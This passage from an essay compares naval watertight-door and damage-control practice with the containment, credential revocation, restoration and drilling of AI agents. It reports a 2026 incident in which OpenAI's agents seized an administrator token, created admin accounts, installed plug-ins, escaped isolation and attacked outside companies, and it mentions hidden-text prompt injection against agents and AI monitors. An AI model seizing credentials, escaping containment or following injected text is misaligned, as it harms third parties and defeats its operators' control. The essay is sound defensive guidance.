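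Pump hoses were part of the reason too. The collision had broken the pipe that supplied the built-in pumping system, and several valves were letting in air, so the crew brought out portable pumps. The pumps' hoses and cables ran through the doors and hatches between watertight compartments, so nobody could close those doors and hatches. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority thinks the portable pumps had no chance of controlling the flooding. The frigate took on about 178 tonnes of water in the nine and a half minutes before it ran aground, or about 19 tonnes a minute. A tug could have brought two more pumps from a nearby terminal, but together they would have removed only about 2.6 tonnes a minute. Engineers run a similar risk when they open temporary connections to repair a failing computer system, because the failure may spread through those connections.

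The officers had one more chance to shut the watertight hatches shortly after 06:00, before the last of them left the ship. They discussed it, but the engineer officer advised against going below, and the captain considered it too dangerous. The investigators found this decision understandable given what the officers knew. People ashore knew more about the ship's stability, but their assessments did not reach the captain.

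The crew had also never learned that the designers counted on the Q-deck, an enclosed working deck at the stern, to be watertight and help keep the ship afloat. Nobody had made sure that the frigates' crews were told. The deck had many hatches, some unmarked, and the crews had no procedure for closing them all in an emergency. Flooding there greatly reduced the ship's buoyancy, but the frigate would still have floated, at a list of about 56 degrees, if the rest of the ship had been closed. The navy's routine chalk, ultrasound and hose tests also missed a leaking door on this deck, which investigators found only by testing it under water pressure.

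The crew had practised damage control, but under much easier conditions. Exercises took place between 08:00 and 20:00, and the damage control officer knew in advance how they would develop. They never included the loss of all contact between the bridge and the damage control headquarters, which happened after the collision. The crew also missed their own target of one comprehensive exercise a week, and 37% of the crew had been replaced since the ship's last major inspection in March.

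Some of the faults were known earlier. In 2013–14, a smoke test showed that smoke could pass through the hollow shafts. Damage control officers emailed one another about it, but nobody entered it in the fault-reporting system. A safety review in 2016 found that the crew had failed to close the ship properly in several exercises, including one in which they abandoned ship.

### Bonhomme Richard, 2020

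The US assault ship Bonhomme Richard caught fire on 12 July 2020 while under repair in San Diego, and the Navy lost the whole ship. The fire began in a storage area full of equipment, packing crates and fuelled vehicles. Federal investigators concluded that someone had started it deliberately, but a court-martial acquitted the sailor the Navy charged. His lawyers argued that faulty vehicles or lithium-ion batteries could have caused it.

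In 14 drills in a row, the crew had failed to get water or another extinguishing agent onto the source of a fire within the time standard, according to the former captain's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, which draws on the Navy's investigation. Bad luck cannot explain this, because a crew with even a 50% chance of meeting the standard in each drill would miss it every time in only about one of 16,000 sets of 14 drills. Few crew members took part in drills, and the crew did not know how to work with civilian firefighters.

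Slow firefighting was only one of the problems. On the morning of the fire, 87% of the ship's fire stations were out of use for maintenance, so even a fast crew would have struggled to get water to the fire. The U.S. Navy also blamed the condition of the ship, poor coordination with firefighters ashore, and weak oversight by commanders in several organisations.

### What the cases can prove

| | Samuel B. Roberts | Helge Ingstad | Bonhomme Richard |
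|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Mine explosion, flooding and fire | Collision and flooding | Fire in a storage area |
| Circumstances | Afternoon, at sea, crew at battle stations | Before dawn, near the shore, most of the crew asleep | In port, under repair |
| Equipment | Extra damage control supplies | Pumping system broken and leaking air | Most fire stations out of use |
| Drills | Unusually frequent | Easier than the accident, and too few full-scale ones | Time standard missed 14 times running |
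| Outcome | Repaired | Scrapped | Total loss |

The best-drilled crew saved their ship and the other two crews did not, but the cases also differ in almost everything else in the table. Navies also celebrate remarkable rescues and investigate disasters, while poorly trained crews who put out a small fire attract little attention. These cases support the value of drills, but we can't use them to estimate how much drills reduce the chance of losing a ship.

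Comparisons of more ships have similar problems. Japanese suicide aircraft sank 12 American destroyers and two small escort carriers in the Second World War, but none of the large fleet carriers. In their book, Middaugh and Pitrof give well-trained crews much of the credit, but the large carriers also had more sailors and repair equipment, and 86% of the attacks were on destroyers or smaller vessels.

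After the Bonhomme Richard fire, the Navy reviewed 15 major fires from a 12-year period and found recurring weaknesses in training, watchkeeping and the storage of flammable material. Because the review covered only ships that had major fires, it cannot show how common these weaknesses were on other ships.

The Norwegian calculations are the best quantitative evidence from these cases because they hold the damage constant and change only whether the ship is closed. They measure the value of closing the doors, something drills are supposed to teach. For damage like Helge Ingstad's, drills that raised the chance of a crew closing the ship in time from 30% to 80% would cut the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Those two percentages are invented, as the investigation gives no real ones. A navy could estimate the real figures by timing crews in unannounced night drills with the lights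 out and the telephones dead.

The two lost ships are stronger evidence for a more modest claim, that a drill can reveal a weakness long before an accident does. Reviewers had seen the Norwegian crew fail to close their ship, and the Bonhomme Richard's crew had 14 failed drills on record, but nobody fixed either problem in time. The U.S. Navy came to a similar view in its review of the 15 fires, which named ineffective learning as one of the main reasons earlier reforms had not lasted. In October 2021 it set up a board to meet every quarter and check whether each reform is still in force and working.

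## Stopping agents, restoring systems and rehearsing both

The US Navy had timed the drills of Bonhomme Richard's crew against a standard, so it knew the crew was too slow. A company that runs agents can time its staff the same way, once it has decided what they should do when an agent fails. They have to notice the problem, decide whether to act, halt the agent, revoke its credentials, cut its connections, find what it left behind, restore what it damaged and restart it. Security teams already do most of this after ordinary break-ins. A standard reference is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST. Agents make the work harder because they act quickly and may have started other programs that keep running without them.

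### Limits that act before people do

If an agent starts deleting records at five a second and the staff need 30 minutes to stop it, it can make 5 × 60 × 30 = 9,000 deletions. Halving the response time would still allow 4,500. If the database let the agent make only 20 deletions a day, the loss would be 20 records even if the staff took all afternoon. The database, rather than the agent's own software, has to enforce this cap.

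A cap on an agent's speed can miss damage that a limit on its scope would catch. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a script for an exercise at an invented hotel-booking company. The company's support agent makes 214 changes to the records of 19 customers in 75 minutes, all under one ticket. At about three changes a minute, this could easily pass for normal work. A rule that each ticket may affect only one customer would have stopped the agent when it reached the second. The online shop could use that rule along with caps on spending and on the number of actions per hour.

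A circuit breaker is a software switch that cuts a failing connection. Nygard's *Release It!* popularized the idea, along with software bulkheads. The usual version counts errors. If a payment company's server fails to answer several times in a row, the breaker blocks further requests for a while, then lets one through as a test and reconnects if it succeeds. This would not stop an agent that was deleting a database, because every deletion would succeed. A breaker for agents has to count dangerous actions that succeed. Only a person should be able to reconnect it, because one successful request doesn't show that the agent is working properly again.

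If the shop normally makes about 50 refunds of £40 a day, its breaker could be set to trip at ten refunds in ten minutes. An agent issuing a refund every two seconds would cost the shop £400 in the 20 or so seconds before the breaker stopped it. An attacker who knew the threshold could take nine refunds every ten minutes without tripping it, or £2,160 an hour. The shop's £3,000 daily limit would end that within about an hour and a half, so the shop needs both the breaker and the limit.

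Operators can also prepare levels of restriction in advance, much as navies do with their door settings. The shop might use four.

| Level | What the agent may do | What triggers the level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Everything its permissions allow | A named manager approves it |
| Guarded | Refund up to £10, with staff approving anything larger | One unexplained alert, or the first week of a new model |
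| Read-only | Look up the current order and draft replies for staff to send | The circuit breaker trips |
| Stopped | Nothing, because its credentials no longer work | The agent uses a credential nobody gave it, or nobody answers an alert within five minutes |

Any employee or monitor should be able to tighten the restrictions, but only the named manager should be able to relax them. If anyone can relax them, someone with a queue of unanswered tickets will be tempted to lift them too soon.

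NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, such as halting an infected container, while letting staff choose other measures themselves. It also suggests authorising suppliers to act on the organisation's behalf. The shop could agree in advance that the payment company will freeze the refund credential if it detects a sudden run of refunds, even if nobody at the shop is awake.

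Attackers use fast agents too. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued as AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure became more widespread.

### Noticing and deciding

Staff can lose much time trying to establish the cause before they act. In the hotel exercise, the team first suspects that the ticket's wording misled the agent. They then find a programming mistake that let a request cover every customer, and someone blames a new version of the model. After an hour, they learn from a log that somebody used the agent's credential from an unfamiliar address to export guest records, almost 90 minutes before the ticket was created. Stopping the agent would have been right under all of these theories, but it would not have disabled the stolen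 credential.

Deciding whether an event meets an official definition can add to the delay. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and notes that they may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The shop's white-text attack would therefore not count, but the first steps in stopping the agent are the same, so a company can classify the incident after the agent has stopped.

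Listing the events that trigger a response helps more. After OpenAI published its report on the July attack, the security firm IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommended clear thresholds for unauthorised access, network scanning, use of credentials and attempts to get around controls. Each should have a prepared way to isolate the agent. Jake Williams, an expert at IANS, said it was "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI failed to add monitoring after it knew agents were exploiting its package service.

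The monitors may also be AI models. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The October guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, points out that attackers can also target the AI tools investigators use to analyse evidence. If the shop asks a model to summarise its logs, the model will read the same white text that fooled the agent. A plain count of refunds is a useful second alarm because it doesn't depend on a model interpreting text.

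The person on call also needs the authority to stop the agent before consulting anyone. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the company consults its lawyers. Those steps could take too long if the agent is deleting data, so the person on call should call the commander and the lawyers after stopping it. A mistaken stop usually takes up some staff time, and the shop can reverse it.

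### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes new rules for the company's own training and testing. Some were already in force and others were still in development.

| In force in August 2026 | Planned or in development |
|---|---|
| Monitors that read models' reasoning alert staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces | Automatic termination of an evaluation if the people paged don't respond within a short time |
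| The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment | A company-wide tool to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task |
| If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity | Set levels of severity, each with its own required response |
| Monitoring covers frontier models' reinforcement learning and evaluations, and internal coding agents | Monitoring of every workload in which a model has tools |

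The report also promises named decision rights, meaning that specific people will decide when to pause work, isolate systems, inform others and approve a restart. It lists these among the things a new protocol "will" do, although OpenAI has said elsewhere that rules on who must respond and who can stop a run are already written.

The pause rule is the most important change because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Under the new rule, the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June would have had to show within half an hour that the alert was false, which they could not have done because it was real.

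The time limits are still long for software. Staff can meet both 30-minute targets and still take an hour from the first sign to pause the agent. An agent making five destructive calls a second could make 18,000 in that hour, in addition to any it made before a monitor detected the problem. OpenAI gives no figures on how often staff meet the targets, so the automatic termination it is still building may prove more valuable than the rules already in force.

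### Why ending the process is not enough

Ending the agent's program stops that program from making more calls, but does not affect anything the agent has already started, stored or given away.

| What survives | What it can still do | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Work for anyone who has a copy | Disable them at the service that accepts them, then test that they fail |
| Temporary tokens already issued | Work until they expire | Make the service check a list of cancelled tokens |
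| Sub-agents | Continue with the permissions they received | Label each one with its parent's task, and stop everything with that label |
| Scheduled jobs | Restart the agent or repeat the damage | Suspend every job that the agent's identity created |
| Requests in a queue | Take effect later | Hold the queue until someone has checked it |
| Stored memory | Give the next session the same false instruction | Set aside the entries from the affected sessions |
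| Accounts and plug-ins the agent added | Let an agent or attacker back in | List everything new since before the incident began |

In Artifactory, OpenAI's package service, agents obtained an administrator's token on 26 June and used it to create two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. They then installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the service. Stopping every agent that night would have left the accounts and plug-ins in place. Responders found them on 5 July, more than a week after the first alert. On 9 July, agents on the rebuilt service obtained access tokens valid for a year.

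Temporary tokens are easy to overlook. Many services check only that a token has a valid signature and has not expired. If the shop revokes a master key at 10:00, such a service will accept a one-hour token issued at 09:59 until 10:59. At five calls a second, an agent could make 17,700 more calls in that time. With a ten-minute token, it could make 2,700.

The staff should suspend the agent's machine, disable its credentials and cut its network connections, even if one of these steps seems sufficient. Suspending the machine instead of deleting it preserves its memory and files for investigators. Disabling the credentials also stops copies of the agent that nobody knows about. Cutting the connections stops programs on the machine that use other credentials.

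These steps can conflict with the investigation. CoSAI advises copying the evidence before containing the incident. In the hotel exercise, the engineer revoking the agent's credential finds a second one with the same name, created 11 days earlier through a former contractor's account. Revoking it would stop the intruder but also remove a lead. NIST accepts that organisations must balance a quick recovery against a thorough investigation, but warns that deliberately delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access.

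If the damage is continuing, the staff should stop it first and accept the loss of some evidence. The shop can reduce that loss by continuously sending logs to a separate account, so most of the evidence is already safe when the alarm goes off. The logs should include everything the model wrote. CoSAI explains that a model may give different outputs from the same input, so investigators can't count on rerunning the agent to recreate what happened.

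### Finding what the agent left behind

The search has to go further back than the first alert. OpenAI later found that agents had written their first known file to Artifactory on 20 April, 68 days before the alert of 27 June. The search also has to go beyond the systems the agent is known to have damaged. NIST advises checking other likely targets, because a superficial search could let the incident continue there indefinitely.

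The shop's staff begin the search with everything the agent's identity created, changed or read. If the agent read a file containing another key, they also have to look up everything done with that key. They follow the same paths as the estimate of the blast radius, but check which ones the agent or an intruder actually used.

The services' own logs are better evidence than the agent's. In the hotel exercise, the agent's log lists the 214 changes but not the theft of guest records, because the thief used the credential from another computer. The team finds the theft only when it asks for the booking system's access log.

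### Restoring what the agent damaged

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied reports that in October 2026 an AI agent deleted the finished edit of a reality television season weeks before its premiere. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that no AI was involved. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) traces the original story to unnamed sources quoted in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said the production company had given the agent access to its server. The case should not count as an agent failure unless better evidence appears.

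The TV4 case shows how much work can be lost when a backup fails, whoever deletes the data. TV4's programme director blamed the loss on the backup. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's report that hundreds of days of work were lost.

An agent shouldn't hold any credential that can change or delete a backup. The simplest arrangement is a backup program that runs in a separate account, whose password the agent never holds, and copies the database using a read-only key. The storage should also refuse all deletions for a fixed period, even from an administrator, in case an agent obtains an administrator's key.

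Backups have to be kept for longer than damage might go unnoticed. Suppose a faulty agent puts wrong addresses into customer records, and the shop notices after 20 days. If the shop keeps daily backups for 14 days, every copy contains wrong addresses. If it keeps them for 60 days, it has a clean copy, but restoring the whole database would also erase 20 days of genuine changes from about 10,000 tickets. It would be better to undo only the faulty agent's changes, which requires a log of the old and new values for each change.

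Restoring from a backup can also bring the problem back, because a copy made after the incident began may contain the agent's scheduled job or its false memory entry. NIST therefore recommends checking backups for corruption and signs of compromise before using them.

Someone also has to test that a restore works and time it. A 500-gigabyte database copied at 100 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes, so a manager who has promised to be back online within an hour will miss the target even if nothing goes wrong. A useful monthly test is to restore the latest backup on an isolated machine, compare record counts and account totals with the live database, and open a few orders to check that they make sense.

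Restoring a backup can't recall an email or a leaked record. If the agent has sent out customer details, the shop can warn the customers, cancel any exposed passwords and inform regulators. CoSAI notes that the legal deadlines for reporting can be strict and differ between countries and industries, so the shop should learn its own before an incident. The payment company may be able to reverse some refunds, but customers will already have spent others.

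### Restarting

It should be easier to stop an agent than to restart it. Under the October guidance, senior executives should hear the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to CyberScoop. That is sensible for a restart, but if it means that staff must reach an executive before pausing anything, it will delay urgent pauses.

NIST wants organisations to fix the root causes and check restored systems before putting them back into use. NIST, NSA and CISA add that developers should verify and strengthen an agent's containment before letting it resume. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why, since an agent was back on the internet within about a day.

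The shop could require all of the following before a restart:

- The staff can explain how the failure began and have tested that the same route no longer works.
- Every old credential and token fails when someone tries it.
- The last search for leftovers found nothing new.
- The restored records match an independent count.
- A manager who isn't responsible for clearing the ticket queue approves.

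The agent can then return in one cell, with read-only access, for a day. If the staff never find the cause, the shop may still restart the agent but should give it less access than before.

### Four ways to rehearse

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident together. In the hotel script, the team receives new information, some of it wrong, at set times over 90 minutes and says what they would do with the people and tools they have now. The organisers then check whether the team named a leader early, preserved the logs before changing anything, and knew who could act if that leader was unreachable. These exercises are inexpensive and good at exposing confusion about authority, but they cannot show whether the revoked key actually stops working.

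In live drills, staff actually stop a program and restore data. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, along with technical drills in which staff practise containment and recovery and measure their response times.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see whether the safeguards respond. Engineers might cut off access to the model provider, or plant a harmless hidden instruction in a ticket. OpenAI is adding programs that regularly test whether its controls work, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

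Timed revocation is the narrowest exercise and probably the best place to start. Someone picks an agent at random, and the staff have to revoke all its credentials. The time is measured until every service rejects all of them, not just until someone clicks "revoke".

CISA held two tabletop exercises with companies and other governments, the first in June 2024, to work out how they would share information about an attack on an AI system (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). The lessons went into a playbook that CISA (2025) published in January 2025, which explains what to report voluntarily and what CISA will do with the information. The playbook would help the shop warn others, but somebody at the shop still has to know how to switch off the agent.

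### A one-hour drill

The shop can run this drill in a test cell with 5,000 dummy customers. A simple script simulates the failing agent, because a real one might not fail when the drill needs it to. The script uses the same kind of key as the agent, but the key works only in the test cell. The script stops by itself after 1,500 calls or five minutes, in case the safeguards fail.

| Minute | What happens | Pass criterion |
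|---|---|---|
| 0 | The script starts deleting records at five a second | The database refuses after 20 deletions, about four seconds in |
| 1 | An alert reaches the person on call | It names the agent, the key and the blocked action |
| 5 | The time for a decision runs out | The person on call has ordered a stop without asking permission, or the system has stopped the agent automatically |
| 8 | The staff suspend the agent's machine and its sub-agents | The services' logs show no new calls, and a copy of the machine is safe |
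| 12 | They disable its credentials | The key and a token issued at minute 11 both fail at every service |
| 15 | They cut its connections | A marker written in the sandbox cannot be read from any other |
| 15–35 | They search for leftovers | They find the second key, scheduled job and false memory entry that the organisers hid |
| 35–50 | They restore the records from backup | All 5,000 match the organisers' list, and none of the leftovers has returned |
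| 60 | A manager decides whether to restart | The manager checks each written condition before deciding |

The hidden job restarts the deletions at minute 30, using the second key, so a team that has declared success too early will get another alert. The organisers should announce the first drill so that people can learn the steps, and run later ones without warning, including at night.

Afterwards, each failed line needs a person responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a repeat of that part of the drill.

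### Whether exercises improve outcomes

There is good evidence that exercises find faults, but much less evidence that they reduce losses. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a national cyber exercise, found that organisations were still discovering points of failure between their technical and business responses as their planning matured. NIST says only that exercises "may" provide helpful information and prepare staff, and gives no figures on results. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary, argues that a completed assessment cannot show whether defences and procedures will work together. That is a good reason to test them together, though the commentary doesn't measure the benefit of doing so.

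A company can measure part of the effect of drills itself. If repeated drills cut the time needed to revoke a key from 25 minutes to 6, an uncapped agent making five calls a second could make 1,800 calls before losing access instead of 7,500. But the staff may only have become better at that particular drill. A large company could learn more by training half its teams, chosen at random, and then giving every team the same unfamiliar drill.

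### The cost of false alarms and live drills

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the shop's 500 daily tickets raises five false alarms a day. If a serious failure happens once in 100 days, only about one alarm in 500 is real. Each 30-minute pause sends about ten tickets to staff, who need 40 minutes to answer them, at a cost of perhaps £15. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that a pause would prevent, and c is the cost of pausing. With p at 1/500 and c at £15, L has to be more than £7,500. A possible leak of the customer table easily justifies a pause, but a suspicious £50 refund doesn't. For the refund, the shop can hold that one payment and let the agent continue.

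Besides taking up staff time, false alarms can make people less attentive. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss a real one too, much as in approval fatigue. NIST advises tuning monitors until both false alarms and missed incidents fall to acceptable levels, though reducing one often increases the other. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to keep the agent offline. Isolating one ticket or cell, where possible, is therefore better than stopping every agent at once.

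Pausing an agent is more dangerous in some jobs than in others. If an agent helps to dispatch ambulances, people could die while it is stopped, so the operator needs a manual procedure to replace it. The operator should rehearse that procedure with the dispatchers before allowing any alarm to stop the agent automatically.

Drills on live systems can cause damage. Revoking a key may break a program that nobody knew was using it, and a restore aimed at the wrong database could overwrite real orders. Staff might also mistake a real attack for part of the exercise. The shop should run the drill in a test copy first and move to one live cell only after the drill has worked in the copy. It should tell one senior person in advance, agree on a phrase that means "this is real", and set a time at which the drill ends whatever happens.

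Routine key replacement is a safer way to practise on the live system. The shop issues the agent a new key, checks that it works, then disables the old one and times how long each service takes to reject it. If an unknown program stops working, the staff can re-enable the old key while they identify the program.

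## Where the comparison with ships fails

The comparison between ships and agents is about structure. Nobody can prevent every breach, so builders put up walls, keep the openings between them few and easy to close, and train people to close them. The comparison doesn't require agents to fail as often as ships, or for the same reasons. But naval methods rely on assumptions about the danger, for example that it won't search for the weakest wall and won't usually break every wall at once. Agents differ from ships in at least seven ways that are relevant to these assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

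### Opponents who look for openings

Agents and attackers can search for openings, while water enters through whichever ones it happens to reach. A door that holds water back today will hold it back tomorrow, but when OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package service that agents had misused, the agents found another way out within about a day.

Suppose a sandbox has 200 exits, and the operator has closed all but one. A random fault has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting the open exit. An attacker who tries a different exit every minute will find the open one in about 100 minutes on average, and in 200 at most. Closing 199 exits therefore protects very well against accidents but only delays a patient attacker.

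For an operator who expects attackers, warships are a better comparison than merchant ships, because their enemies kept redesigning the weapons used against them. As navies strengthened the sides of their hulls, weapon designers developed magnetic fuses that could set off a torpedo or mine beneath the keel. The German navy tested sections of hull with real underwater explosions before the First World War, and the operator should likewise test a sandbox with the best attacks available. Merchant practice is still a fair guide to plain mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong branch.

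Attackers can develop new attacks on AI agents faster than navies could develop new weapons, which took years. They can also try a thousand attacks on the same agent overnight for almost no money, which no enemy could do to a ship with torpedoes. Operators therefore have to repeat their tests far more often than shipbuilders did.

### Agents that share a weakness

Flooding in one compartment doesn't weaken the steel at the other end of the ship. But if ten agents run the same model, a hidden sentence that fools one may fool them all, however well the operator has separated them. A single cause can also damage several compartments of a ship, as when one light blow opened six of the Titanic's. Those six were next to each other, though, and a designer can plan for damage to neighbouring compartments, whereas agents that share a model can fail together wherever they are.

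The beta-factor calculation showed how much such a common cause matters, but its value of β was a guess. Studies of how often different models make the same mistake provide some evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if each had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

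Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the official answer is mistaken, two good models will appear to make the same mistake. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of β. It still gives reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, because both may choose the same tempting wrong answer.

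Programmers met the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. In the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 inputs would have made two or more of them fail, but 429 did.

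Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The specification depended on the smallest circle containing three points, but the programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages, though the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the entrance test had no failures.

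Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting helps much less when two of the three programs make the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

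Using different models gives some protection. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems.

| Programs that vote | Fully correct | Share of the possible gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no vote | 88% | – |
| Five programs from at least two models | 91% | 44% |
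| Five programs from one model | 94% | 24% |

The last column shows the actual gain as a share of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models nearly doubled that share, while changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference. Ten agents with different instructions may therefore be almost as alike as ten with the same instructions. The groups from one model were still correct more often, probably because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the first tests. Adding weak models for variety could reduce accuracy more than the variety improves it.

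Studies have reached different conclusions about whether better models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Both results may be right, because one study had models choose from a list and the other had them write programs. A buyer therefore has to measure how much the errors of the particular models overlap, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring again whenever one of the models changes.

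*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a fairly easy way to estimate whether models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers together. Compression saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two answers with a similar structure take up less space compressed together than separately. After correcting for the length of the answers and the characters used, the researchers found that models whose answers had less structure in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

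Groups of five models, chosen for these differences, then voted on answers. They got 11.4 wrong per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. That reduction of about a tenth is modest, and the tests included neither attackers nor agents with tools. Mixing models is worth doing if it is easy, but it doesn't make their failures independent.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a second safeguard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a safeguard that fails in different situations from the first can be more useful than one that fails less often. Suppose the online shop's AI filter misses ten of every 100 attacks. A second AI filter misses only five, but all five are among those ten, so five attacks get past both. A plain rule, such as a cap on refunds, misses 30 of every 100, but its misses are unrelated to the first filter's, so it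 would let through only three of the ten.

### Past frequencies and future attacks

IMO's subdivision index relies on records of past collisions. Strengthening a ship's bow doesn't make a collision at the stern more likely, but an attacker who finds one route closed will try another.

The invented ship with five cases of damage scored 0.81 on the index, although the fifth case always sank it. That score is a reasonable summary of the ship's chances if collisions happen at random, but an opponent who can choose where to strike will pick the fifth case every time and always sink the ship. Operators who expect attackers should therefore look at the worst case as well as the average.

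Tests against known attacks have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Nuclear security has a method for dealing with rare, intelligent attackers. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) explains that the regulator specifies a "design basis threat", the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Mock attackers then try to break in, using harmless weapons similar to those in laser tag. More dangerous sites must withstand stronger threats.

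The shop could require that an outsider with ten customer accounts and a week to adapt be unable to take more than £500 or see anyone else's records, and then hire someone to try. This requirement is closer to the 1891 committee's fixed rules than to the index. Fixed rules work better against attackers than a probability calculation does, though they look cruder.

The weak point is the choice of which threat to defend against. Bunn calls this choice inevitably political because it balances the cost of security against the remaining risk. In 2003 the US regulator raised its secret standard for the threat that nuclear power plants must be able to defend against, but the new threat was reportedly still far smaller than the force that attacked on September 11, 2001.

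### Damage that looks like ordinary work

Damage by an AI agent can be harder to notice than flooding. Water in an engine room is obviously in the wrong place, and a naval architect can calculate how it will spread. But if hidden text tricks the shop's agent into approving a refund, the payment record looks the same as the record of a refund to an honest customer. Staff may also see the danger and not recognise it, as when OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board and let the run continue.

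Flooding on a ship is not always obvious either. The crew of the frigate Helge Ingstad did not expect water in a gear room that the collision hadn't damaged, but they knew it was water once they found it. A shop may never know that anything is wrong with a single false refund, even after examining it.

A shop can often detect false claims by counting the claims it receives. Suppose customers normally make 12 valid claims a day for damaged parcels. If the claims arrive independently, the daily number typically varies by about √12, or 3.5, so five false claims a day would not stand out. Over 30 days, however, the shop expects 360 valid claims, give or take about 19, so an extra 150 would be unmistakable. By then, at £50 each, the false claims would have cost £7,500.

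Counting works less well for leaks, because copying a record leaves the original in place and doesn't change any total, so the shop has to rely more on blocking access beforehand.

Operators can also make part of the system as predictable as a bulkhead, even though nobody can calculate exactly what a model will do with a strange ticket. If a database rejects every deletion after the twentieth, its designers can calculate the largest possible loss without knowing anything about the model.

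### What still works when everything is shut

A ship still floats with all its watertight doors closed, but an agent may be useless without any connections. The shop's support agent, for example, can't answer a question about an order it can't look up. Operators will therefore often be under more pressure than a ship's crew to leave something open. OpenAI's isolated agents still needed software packages, and they escaped through the service that supplied those packages.

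A sealed ship isn't fully useful either, so navies have several door settings. Agents have the advantage that an operator can usually switch them off, which a crew cannot do with a damaged ship in the middle of the ocean. If the shop switched off its agent, it would have a queue of unanswered emails.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the situation. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. This works because a carrier usually has little other traffic around it, so flying past is almost always safe. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on another runway.

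An operator should therefore find out what happens if the agent stops halfway through each task. An agent that moves customer records between databases might delete the old copy before it finishes writing the new one. If it writes and checks the new copy first, anyone can stop it at any moment without losing a record.

### Harm to outsiders

The Titanic's sinking killed people who were aboard, but if the shop's agent leaks the customer table, most of the victims will be people who never chose to use an agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and a user's account at another company, according to Axios.

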